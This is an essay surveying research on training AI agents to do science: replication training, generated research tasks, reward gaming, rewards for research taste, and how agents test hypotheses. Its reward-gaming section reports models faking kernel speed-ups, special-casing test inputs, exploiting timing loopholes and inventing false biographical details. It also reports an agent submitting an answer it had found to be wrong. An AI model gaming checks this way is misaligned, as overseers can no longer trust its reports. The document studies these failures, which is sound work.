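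For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric would focus on the paper's claim rather than on details such as the range of the axes. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then had ten minutes to examine the agent's code, the record of its work and the original figure. It could also rerun the code. It gave a score from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions, and their average was the reward:

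- how closely the new figure resembled the original
- how well the results supported the paper's claim
- whether the experiment implemented and tested what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating

The same judge can give the same work different scores, so in the later stages of training the judge scored every attempt three times and the researchers took the mean. The judge also divided the credit for each attempt among the agent's turns (single messages or actions), and turns with more credit had more influence on the update. Most of the credit went to early and middle turns, where the agent made the decisions that the rest of the work relied on. Turns that delegated work to Codex got more credit than others.

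Before training, the small model managing Codex did worse than every other agent in the comparison, including Codex working alone. After training, Faraday outscored both Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the training tasks. It outscored both on 60% of the test tasks, which is much better evidence of transfer because it hadn't practised on them. Its average score there was 6% above Claude's and 8% above Codex's.

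The researchers also tried to get the same improvement from better instructions. Over 24 rounds, Claude read the judged attempts and rewrote Codex's prompt. The final prompt described the mistakes Codex had been making, but Codex hardly improved. This fits Polanyi's view that knowing the rules of a skill is different from having it.

One task involved a 2002 paper about training a small neural network to produce a regular rhythm. Both agents failed to train the network at first. When Faraday's coding assistant tried to build the network by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked a moment in training when the output looked right. Its figure could therefore match the paper's even if the network hadn't learned the task. The researchers chose such examples from the cases where Faraday's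 lead was largest, so they show the best results of Faraday's training. Across the training tasks, Faraday did better because it ran fuller experiments, supported its claims better and produced figures closer to the papers' own. It only matched Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the paper's method.

All of these scores come from the judge that supplied the rewards, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. To check, 20 people who had or were working towards a PhD ranked attempts 117 times without knowing which agent had made them. For 76 of these rankings, the researchers chose tasks on which the rubric judge disagreed with a simpler judge that used the same prompt for every paper. People agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which could be chance (p = 0.109). On these tasks, two people put a pair of attempts in the same order about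 65% of the time, and a person and the rubric judge did so about 60% of the time. Two runs of the rubric judge agreed about 83% of the time. So the judge is fairly consistent, but its rankings only loosely match those of the experts, who don't agree much with one another either.

The other 41 rankings covered only attempts where the judge put Faraday well ahead. People ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of these rankings. This supports the judge's verdict when the gap is large, but Falck and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

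Two further experiments removed parts of the method. In the first, the researchers spread credit evenly over the turns of a late version of Faraday, and training collapsed after about 50 rounds. But Faraday had already trained for 490 rounds with evenly spread credit, so the experiment only shows that dividing credit unevenly mattered late in training. In the second, the small model had to write all the code itself. It did consistently worse, even with twice as much time per task, and its training collapsed after about 300 rounds.

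### Does replication prepare a model for original research?

Falck and colleagues think learning to replicate papers also helps a model do new research, because filling the gaps in a paper may take the same skills as designing a new experiment, and because many human researchers start with replication. To test the idea, they had Claude write two altered versions of each of ten papers. One version made the original claim about a different dataset or setting, and the other made a different claim, usually the opposite one, about the original setting. The judge preferred Faraday's work to Codex's on 19 of these 20 tasks.

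This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent could score well by confirming something false. One of the original papers introduced Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and showed that leaving out a certain correction step can make training unstable. In the altered version, the step is unnecessary. If the original is right, a good experiment should contradict the altered version, but the rubric gives points for supporting the altered paper's claim and resembling its figure. The researchers also caution that they never compared the judge with people on these tasks.

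The training has a similar problem. The 100 papers are well known and highly cited, and most of their findings probably hold up, so Faraday had little practice at concluding that a claim is wrong. An agent that learns to expect every claim to be true could become a poor scientist, even if it is a good assistant. Falck and colleagues say that a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a finding does not replicate.

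Replication also gives the agent a question, a hypothesis and an outline of the method. It probably teaches the middle of a project, which includes designing a small experiment that really tests the claim, supervising an assistant and using a limited budget well. Original research needs all of these skills, and some may carry over to bigger projects. With up to eight hours and eight graphics processors, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight replications, though eight is too few to be confident.

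### Research tasks from a generator

A model that practises on a few hundred tasks may learn to solve those tasks without learning the general skill. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a program that produces new tasks automatically. In each task, an agent has to invent part of a machine-learning algorithm.

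DiscoGen starts from a working program in one of 14 areas, such as image classification or predicting greenhouse gases. It marks one or more components for the agent to rewrite, for example the loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The agent can run experiments on some datasets, but its final score comes from others it never sees, so an algorithm that only suits the practice datasets will do badly.

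The number of tasks grows quickly because the parts combine. For an area with m replaceable components, d datasets and b versions of the starting program, the number is

N = 6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

The 6 comes from three possible goals (accuracy, speed or energy use) and two starting points (an empty component or a standard one). The first bracket is the number of ways to choose at least one component. The second is the number of ways to assign each dataset to practice, the final test or neither, with at least one dataset for practice and one for the final test. Greenhouse gas prediction has two components, four datasets and one version, so it gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

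The 14 areas together contain about 99 billion tasks, but the tasks are far less varied than that number suggests. One area accounts for 98% of them, and many differ only in which datasets are used for which role. Goldie and colleagues picked a small fixed set of tasks, DiscoBench, for testing agents. The best of three open models from 2025 produced working code only about 40% of the time on the DiscoBench tasks that required rewriting every component.

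To see whether a variety of tasks helps, they had another model improve the agent's prompt over 30 rounds, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They then tested the agent on areas not used in those rounds. Its Elo rating, a measure based on pairwise comparisons as in chess, was 983 with one task, 994 with five, 1000 with ten and 1024 with thirty. A lead of 41 points corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The gain was clearer on new tasks from familiar areas, where the rating rose from 965 to 1067, equivalent to winning about 64% of comparisons. Raileanu co-wrote the paper, and these results appear to be the early signs of transfer she reported. They suggest that variety helps, but only the prompt changed, not the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

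Zhou and colleagues did change the model's weights. Their main obstacle was time, because running a single piece of code on a real competition took 196 seconds on average. They used language models to turn 60 real competitions into 848 artificial ones, each with at most 200 examples whose labels followed a hidden rule with some added noise. This cut the average running time to 14 seconds, which was fast enough for GRPO.

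They then tested the trained models on 22 real competitions. The smallest model went from three medals to five, the middle one from four to five, and the largest from three to six. A few extra medals could be luck, but all three models improved. On 62 other competitions, with a scaffold it had not trained in, the largest model's score against human competitors rose from 29 to 39. A version trained only to imitate Claude's attempts at the original 60 competitions fell to 7, mostly because it rarely submitted a valid entry. With another scaffold, the middle model gained almost nothing from its training.

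Imitation can work better with more examples. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 make many attempts at 555 generated research tasks, then trained smaller models to imitate about 17,000 of the better attempts. Unlike papers, these records include the failed experiments and the debugging. The smaller models' scores on MLGym, a set of AI research tasks, rose by 6% to 9%. But a model trained by imitation learns its teacher's habits as well as its skills. GPT-5 never beat the starting program on 195 of the 555 tasks, so it produced few good examples for those tasks. With reinforcement learning, a model could in principle find a method that its teacher never used.

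Practice at programming alone may not be enough to train a model to do research. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a wide range of artificial tasks for agents improved a model's scores on three tool-use benchmarks. Training only on code and search did not improve those scores. These benchmarks don't test research, but the result is a reason to doubt that getting better at code will automatically make a model better at the rest of a scientist's work.

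Training in these studies did transfer to new tasks, but only to similar ones. Zhou's models transferred what they learned in artificial competitions to real ones, and Faraday's test tasks were still replications. None of these studies trained a model on one research pattern, such as designing a control, and then measured whether it used that pattern in a different kind of project. That would be a more direct test of whether pattern-based training works.

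### Reward gaming

Reward gaming means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Some of the best-documented cases come from training models to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Making kernels faster is a common task in AI research, and it seems ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the output is right and time the run.

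Liu and colleagues gave a model working programs and rewarded it for faster versions that used kernels it wrote. Some of these versions contained a kernel that never ran. One of them also skipped the real computation in training mode, which made it look very fast. The researchers responded by recording which kernels ran, timing each program in both of its modes, and marking it incorrect if it ran none of the model's kernels in either.

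A subtler problem remained, which the researchers call "lazy optimization". The model would write a kernel for a trivial step, such as adding up a few numbers, and leave the slow parts of the program alone. The share of correct programs that were at least as fast as the originals kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 rounds. The researchers changed the reward to favour kernels that speed up the parts of a program that take the most time. On one section of a standard test, 31.6% of the final model's programs were at least 1.2 times as fast as the originals, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5.

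GRPO can make gaming worse. According to *Kevin* (2025), which describes similar training, gaming typically appears when the tasks are too hard for the model. Suppose seven of eight attempts fail and get 0, and the eighth gets 1 by copying the original program. The copy's advantage is about 2.65, nearly twice that of the best attempt at the night photography task, so training strongly reinforces copying. Kevin's developers switched to a more capable starting model, which made honest successes more common. They also gave no reward to programs that still called the standard library's operations.

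Developers usually find a loophole in a test only after a model has used it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a test that timed only the main queue of work on the processor, so work in other queues didn't count toward the measured time. The paper concludes that nobody can anticipate such loopholes before training starts.

More capable models still game their scores. One problem in a kernel benchmark asks for a faster version of an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. All the numbers in the test were positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 achieved an apparent 374-fold speed-up by writing a program that returned the data unchanged if it had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and ran a real kernel otherwise.

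The same thing happens when the task is closer to research. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, had models propose better ways to train a small language model, ran the experiments automatically and used the results as scores. The small model's job was to predict the next token in a text. Several times during development, a proposed change let it see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers froze the settings of the evaluation and made the small model predict one token at a time, so that it had no later tokens to look at. (Their training also narrowed the range of ideas, which is a separate problem.)

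Falck and colleagues suggest that a judge that examines a whole attempt afterwards may be harder to exploit than a fixed test, and they hid the rubrics from Faraday. But when a reward has several parts, a model can raise one score at the expense of another. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model wrote short biographies for a reward that included separate scores for detail and correctness. Without monitoring, training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The overall score still looked good, even though the model had learned to add plausible dates, names and places that were often false.

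Faraday's reward is also an average of several scores, so the model could in principle have learned to sacrifice honest methods for a better-looking figure. Its integrity scores suggest that it didn't, but they come from the same judge. Gaming would also be harder to detect in original research. An engineer would be suspicious of a 374-fold speed-up, but a false finding can look reasonable, and a new question has no published figure to compare it with.

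## Can a model learn which research is worth doing?

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, which experiments would be informative and when to give up an approach. It is probably the hardest part of research to train with reinforcement learning.

A model learning to choose research questions would be rewarded late, because a biologist may need three years to answer a question, and other biologists may need another ten to find out whether the answer mattered. A researcher also makes only a few dozen such choices in a career, while a single training run can require tens of thousands of scored attempts. And scientists seldom publish their failures. If twenty laboratories try an idea that doesn't work, and only the one that gets a positive result by luck publishes, a model that learns from papers will learn that the idea works.

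Optimists reply that people also learn taste from feedback, so a model with enough feedback should be able to learn it too. Nanda's advice to make predictions and check them already resembles a training loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. But waiting decades for each reward is impractical, so researchers have tried several faster substitutes.

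### Citations as the reward

Citations are a large record of which papers scientists found useful. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a model called Scientific Judge to read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reason about them, and predict which had more citations. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

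The best version judged 82.7% of the test pairs correctly, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model gave it again with the papers in reverse order, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%. The trained judge did just as well on papers from 2025, all published after its training papers. Training on computer science alone also raised its accuracy by about 3 points in mathematics and 6 in physics, so some of what makes papers popular is shared across fields.

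A smaller version of the judge then supplied the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which read a paper and proposed follow-up research. It is hard to give a single idea a meaningful mark, but easier to say which of two ideas is better. So Scientific Thinker wrote a group of G ideas, the judge compared each one with all the others, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won:

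r_i = (number of ideas that idea i beats) / (G − 1)

In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the other three gets 2/3.

Three large language models then voted on the results, and the trained model's idea beat the untrained model's for 81.5% of the test papers. But most of this improvement had little to do with citations. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained to predict citations, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. Language models already favour some kinds of ideas over others, and a model trained to score well with one of them will probably score well with others. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they would work.

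Citations also partly measure fashion. In one example, Scientific Judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would get more citations than a paper on producing artificial training data, partly because methods for producing data go out of date quickly. That is a sensible way to predict what other researchers will read, but it doesn't assess either paper's science. Tong and colleagues did check some simpler explanations, and the judge's accuracy still rose by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by author and institution, and on pairs matched by topic.

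The delay is harder to fix. A paper that goes uncited for ten years and is then widely cited would count as a failure if it entered the data during those ten years. *TastyBench* reports that leading models were bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, and suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. Rewarding a model for citations would also push it towards questions that are already popular, where a field needs extra help least.

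### Forecasting which idea will work

Measured results are better evidence than popularity. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took results from public leaderboards, which rank AI methods by their scores on a standard test, and built 11,488 pairs of methods. For each pair, a model read the research goal and a description of both methods with the results removed, then predicted which had scored better. One goal was to detect cyberattacks in network traffic without raising too many false alarms.

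GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A model with only 8 billion weights reached 77.1% after learning from the correct answers. If a laboratory can test only one of two ideas, a forecaster that accurate would pick the better one about three times in four.

The researchers also wanted the model to explain its forecasts, so they used reinforcement learning to train a version that reasons before it answers. At first this version gamed its reward and left its reasoning unfinished. They then trained it to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning, and it reached 71.35% accuracy, which is still lower than the version that answers without reasoning. Much of the skill may be pattern recognition that is hard to put into words, as Polanyi would have expected. If so, the written reasons may not be what makes the forecasts accurate.

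The data leave out many of the decisions that researchers find hardest. A leaderboard contains only methods that somebody finished and reported, and Mule and colleagues excluded near ties. Even a perfect forecaster of this kind would help only after someone had chosen a goal worth pursuing.

### Predicted experiments as the reward

A forecaster can also replace experiments during training. Suppose a model is learning to suggest improvements to other language models. Testing one suggestion means training a language model with the change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that this takes about 45 hours on a top graphics processor, even for a model with only 486 million weights. A typical reinforcement learning run might have 100 rounds, with 32 situations per round and 8 suggestions for each. Testing all 25,600 suggestions would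 take more than a million processor-hours and cost over $16 million.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether a language model can predict the results of such experiments without running them. They collected 2,653 completed experiments from nine settings, which included training models from scratch, improving existing models and making models run faster. Claude Opus 5 read a description of each proposed change and predicted how much it would help. The researchers compared its ranking of the changes with the actual ranking using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

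Claude averaged 0.51 over five settings when it had no past results to read, and 0.77 when it had records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, but less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five settings.

These records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models, and the worst model with the records scored higher (0.638) than the best model without them (0.621). Making one model reason for much longer raised its score from 0.609 to 0.648, but giving it the records raised it to 0.892. This supports the optimists' hypothesis, since the same model showed much better judgement after reading about more experiments. It also suggests that a company's private records of failed experiments could be very valuable for training.

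Experience can still mislead. One of the nine settings already used Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. When the proposed change was a variant of Muon, a simple statistical method predicted an improvement because most similar changes had helped in other settings. The variant did harm instead. Claude had no records to draw on, but it predicted the amount of harm almost exactly. It had read a description of the starting point, so it could take into account that Muon was already in use.

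Lin and colleagues used a predictor like this to train a model that makes suggestions, called the proposer. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The proposer reads about a model, how it is trained and what earlier experiments found, and writes several suggestions.
2. The predictor, a language model that starts with 100 real results in its prompt, estimates the gain from each suggestion.
3. Software divides each estimate by a typical gain for that task, so that tasks with large gains don't dominate, and caps extreme values.
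4. Unusual suggestions get a small bonus. A suggestion that repeats an earlier one scores below every valid new one, and a suggestion that can't run gets a fixed penalty.
5. As in GRPO, training reinforces the suggestions that scored above the group's average.

The third step is

r = clip(ĝ / τ, −c, c)

where ĝ is the predicted gain, τ is the typical gain and c is the cap. Suppose τ is 0.01 and c is 2 (these numbers are made up). Predicted gains of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01 become rewards of 2, 1 and −1. A fourth suggestion repeats an old one, so it gets −1.5. Leaving out the bonus, the average is 0.125, and the first suggestion's advantage is 1.875.

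If the predictor is wrong about that first suggestion, training reinforces a bad idea. The proposer learns to write more of what the predictor overrates and less of what it underrates, so the errors don't cancel out over time. Its suggestions also become less like the experiments in the predictor's records, which makes the predictions less reliable. When Lin and colleagues never updated the records, the predictor eventually ranked new suggestions worse than random. To solve this, they paused at intervals, ran the suggestions the predictor rated highest, where an overestimate does the most damage, and added the real results to its records.

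They then ran real experiments on tasks that the proposer had not trained on. For ordinary language models, its suggestions produced an average gain of 17 on the researchers' scale, compared with 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Before training, the proposer had scored −8, meaning its suggestions made results worse on average. The improvement is impressive for a model with 27 billion weights, but about 39% of its suggestions still made results worse. When GPT-6 Sol could read 300 past results, that figure was only 30% for its suggestions, and the proposer beat it in just 52% of direct comparisons. The proposer's higher average therefore came mostly from bigger successes. The goal was always to make a language model better at predicting text, so the proposer learned which changes are worth testing for that goal but did not learn how to choose a goal.

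### Reward models for ideas

Many research questions can't be settled by a leaderboard or a cheap experiment. For those, *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined several imperfect signals by training a model on 19,670 pairs of ideas. The researchers used peer reviews to decide which idea was better in some pairs, and citations in others. They also created artificial pairs, for example by matching an idea with a version they had deliberately made worse.

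The trained model, IdeaReward, gives each idea a score r. Its training assumes that the difference between two scores determines how likely the first idea is to be better:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, it has a 73% chance of being the better idea.

Xin and colleagues first tested 23 existing judges on recent pairs. The best was right 62.8% of the time when the answer was based on peer reviews and 60.6% when it was based on citations. Guessing would score 50%. IdeaReward scored 67.8% on peer reviews and 72.4% on citations. Judges that could search the literature consistently mistook already published ideas for new ones.

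Scientific Judge scored only 51.6% on this test's pairs based on reviews, although Tong and colleagues report up to 88.5% for similar pairs from a machine-learning conference. The tests differ in several ways, but what the judge reads probably matters a lot. It normally reads abstracts, which tend to mention the results. Xin and colleagues instead gave it a summary of each paper's question, motivation, method and planned experiments. So some of its apparent foresight may have come from reading the results.

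The stronger version of IdeaReward agreed with experts 98% of the time about which idea was better in 50 pairs, each with one human idea and one AI idea. This result is suspicious because its training also included pairs of human and AI ideas, so it may have learned to recognise AI writing. A model trained on this reward could then learn to sound more human without having better ideas.

A general standard of taste may also be the wrong target, because good researchers like different things. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. The reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's other preferences with 77% accuracy. The second researcher's reward model predicted the first researcher's preferences almost as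 well, at 75%, but Claude Haiku's was only 54% accurate. Claude Haiku's reward model predicted the second researcher's preferences with 46% accuracy.

The three language models agreed with one another much more than with the two researchers. Two people are far too few to establish human taste, but this disagreement is a reason to discount the vote by three language models in Tong's experiment. Gu and colleagues also used the reward models to train small models that propose ideas. The two researchers preferred the small models' ideas to those from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 36 of 60 comparisons, which could be luck.

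### Human ideas against AI ideas

The best-known comparison of human and AI ideas comes from Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford. In 2024 they recruited more than a hundred researchers who study language processing. Some wrote project ideas, and others reviewed a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* notes that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was less convincing at evaluating proposals than at writing them.

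In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the team then had 43 researchers each spend more than a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other researchers reviewed the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many of them. An idea is easy to overrate before anyone has tried it, because its problems haven't appeared yet.

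Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so these results are poor evidence about current models. The lesson about method still applies, and it is a reason to doubt any reward based on how good an idea looks on paper. More recent studies have mostly looked at choosing experiments and choosing questions separately, and models are much better at choosing experiments.

### Choosing the next experiment

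In early 2026, Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project. It picked 129 moments from sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Various models read the session up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

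Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, the 95% interval for the 64% figure is roughly 56% to 72%.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the human choice had been poor, so a model could win with an ordinary suggestion. The judge also had hindsight, and as another Claude model it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the human choice was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If poor and strong human choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of the time against poor choices and 20% against strong ones would win 42% overall. Anthropic doesn't say how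 common each was, but skilled researchers probably make strong choices more often than poor ones. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they have overtaken people.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's August 2026 report, which includes a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview got 64% on the next-step test, so these scores probably come from a different test. Anthropic assessed a later model, Mythos 5.1, as still "well below" its human researchers and engineers.

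The strongest evidence that AI can choose experiments better than people comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight unpublished, open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent runs them. Every model uses the same agent, so a model cannot win by being a better programmer. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard.

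TasteVal measures taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. Someone who matches an expert's result with half the computing has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times as high as the human standard, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small or very large. The test used only eight problems, and people chose all of them.

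The rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. The computing advantage of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a sharp acceleration. Their final scores on the problems doubled about every 15 months, with no acceleration, possibly because early progress on such problems is much easier than late progress. A model could then reach a given score with much less computing but not finish far ahead.

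### Choosing the question

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested both skills in political science. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist who had advised Hall, as examples of good taste. Doctoral candidates and language models then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which.

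The graders considered how convincingly each design would answer its question, and how much the answer would teach people. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten him on design, because they learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule affects one group but not a similar one. But most of the models still lost to him on the value of their questions.

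Hall and Myers note that their human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, and they wonder whether question quality in political science is a meaningful target at all. That goes a little too far, because if the grades were pure noise, the models would have won about half the time. Something made Snyder's questions look better overall, even if the graders couldn't agree on individual cases. The contest was also hard, because the models' proposals competed with highly cited papers from a famous career.

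Researchers in AI safety disagree just as much. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their ratings, they agreed 68% of the time on the preferences they still felt strongly about.

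Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 pairs on which a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these answers. Claude Fable 5 got 60%, narrowly above chance, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Reasoning for longer raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Many of its remaining mistakes came from overvaluing proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt. This tendency is useful in an assistant, but researchers sometimes need to notice that a question was badly chosen.

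The low initial agreement is a serious problem for training. If one expert's opinion barely predicts another's, a model rewarded for matching individual opinions would learn mostly from noise. Discussion seems to remove some of this noise, partly by catching simple mistakes such as misreading a proposal. But each researcher spent two and a half hours rating and discussing the proposals for just five prompts, so producing rewards this way for tens of thousands of attempts would take a huge amount of researchers' time.

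*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) avoids expert ratings by testing whether models can reach ideas that people later published. In a method resembling Twenty Questions, a model asks multiple-choice questions about a hidden paper and gives a probability to each possible answer. A second model that knows the paper selects the right one. The first model then receives a penalty of −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that answer. Unexpected answers therefore carry larger penalties, and an answer with a probability of 0.30 adds 1.74 bits.

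On 87 recent deep learning papers, Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to produce the central idea. Wen and colleagues prove that a model that needs K bits of help has at least a 2^−K chance of producing the idea unaided. For 69.9 bits, this guarantees only about one chance in 10²¹. The true chance could be much higher, and a model doesn't have to reproduce any particular paper to have good ideas. Choosing at random among three different models lowered the median to 55.8 bits, which suggests that different models tend to find different ideas. Every paper in the test had topped a daily popularity ranking, so the test is also biased toward popular work.

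## Do AI agents test and revise their ideas as the scientific method requires?

People often waste good experiments by ignoring the results, and they often fail to look for evidence against their own ideas, so it would be unfair to compare AI agents with an ideal scientist.

### How people test their ideas

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to find it. The students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

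The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. They tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and were told each time that the numbers fit. Only six of the 29 got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had tried eight sets on average, while the 22 who announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 had never tried a set that conflicted with any of their own reasons.

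After students were told their rule was wrong, the next set of numbers they tried still fit that rule more than half the time. One student said the rule was a series with regular steps, learned that this was wrong, and then said that the third number exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the first, which is the same rule.

Psychologists came to call this habit confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of it is a reasonable strategy that Wason's task happens to punish. A positive test examines a case that should fit if the hypothesis is true, and a negative test examines one that shouldn't. Which kind can expose a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose the hypothesis is "numbers that go up by two":

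| True rule | Positive test that refutes the hypothesis | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | None exists | 1, 2, 10 (fits the rule) |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (doesn't fit) | None exists |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 (doesn't fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits the rule) |

Wason deliberately created the situation in the first row. In the second row, someone who ran only negative tests would never discover the mistake. For example, an astronomer whose theory predicts planets around too many kinds of star has to look at stars where the theory predicts planets to discover that it is wrong.

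Klayman and Ha also describe a version of the task in which the experimenter called each set either DAX or MED, instead of saying whether it fit the rule. People did much better because they looked for examples of both kinds, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. So "try to refute your favourite hypothesis" is good advice, but counting someone's negative tests is a crude way to measure whether they followed it.

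### What agents do with their evidence

Ríos-García and colleagues studied how AI agents behave when given scientific tasks in eight areas, in more than 25,000 runs. Each agent used one of three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. In four areas, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope, the route to the answer is fairly well defined. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires a search through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to form hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra (as DENDRAL did), find out which ions are in a solution, or work out how hidden resistors are connected.

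The best agents scored nearly perfectly on some of the well-defined tasks, but below 60% on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion tasks.

A trace is the record of what an agent wrote and did during a run. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of 626 traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments (settling on an answer). Claude also drew arrows between related steps, such as from a hypothesis to the test that examined it, and from the test's result to a judgement that used it. The steps and arrows form a graph of the agent's reasoning. Evidence counts as unused if no arrow leads from it to another step.

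The agent left evidence unused in 68% of traces and stated a hypothesis it never tested in 53%. It revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of traces, and used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested a list of molecules with the right chemical formula. The list had 20 candidates, including the correct one, but Claude ignored the list and guessed structures one at a time. In another run, it simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed one from three. It wrote that the proposal must be wrong, then submitted it anyway because simulations can contain errors.

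Ríos-García and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that agents reason in the same way whatever the task demands. The share of traces with unused evidence fell from 82% in the well-defined areas to 60% in those that require hypotheses. But agents rarely ran several tests on one hypothesis in any area, and harder versions of a task didn't make them more careful.

### How bad are these numbers?

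The percentages are easy to misread. A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent left even one result unused, so an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to fail. This probably explains why the strongest of the three models looks worst on that measure:

| Share of traces in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| left evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
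| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| tested one hypothesis in several ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The labelling instructions also counted every tool output as evidence. That would include a message confirming that a file exists, which an agent has no reason to discuss.

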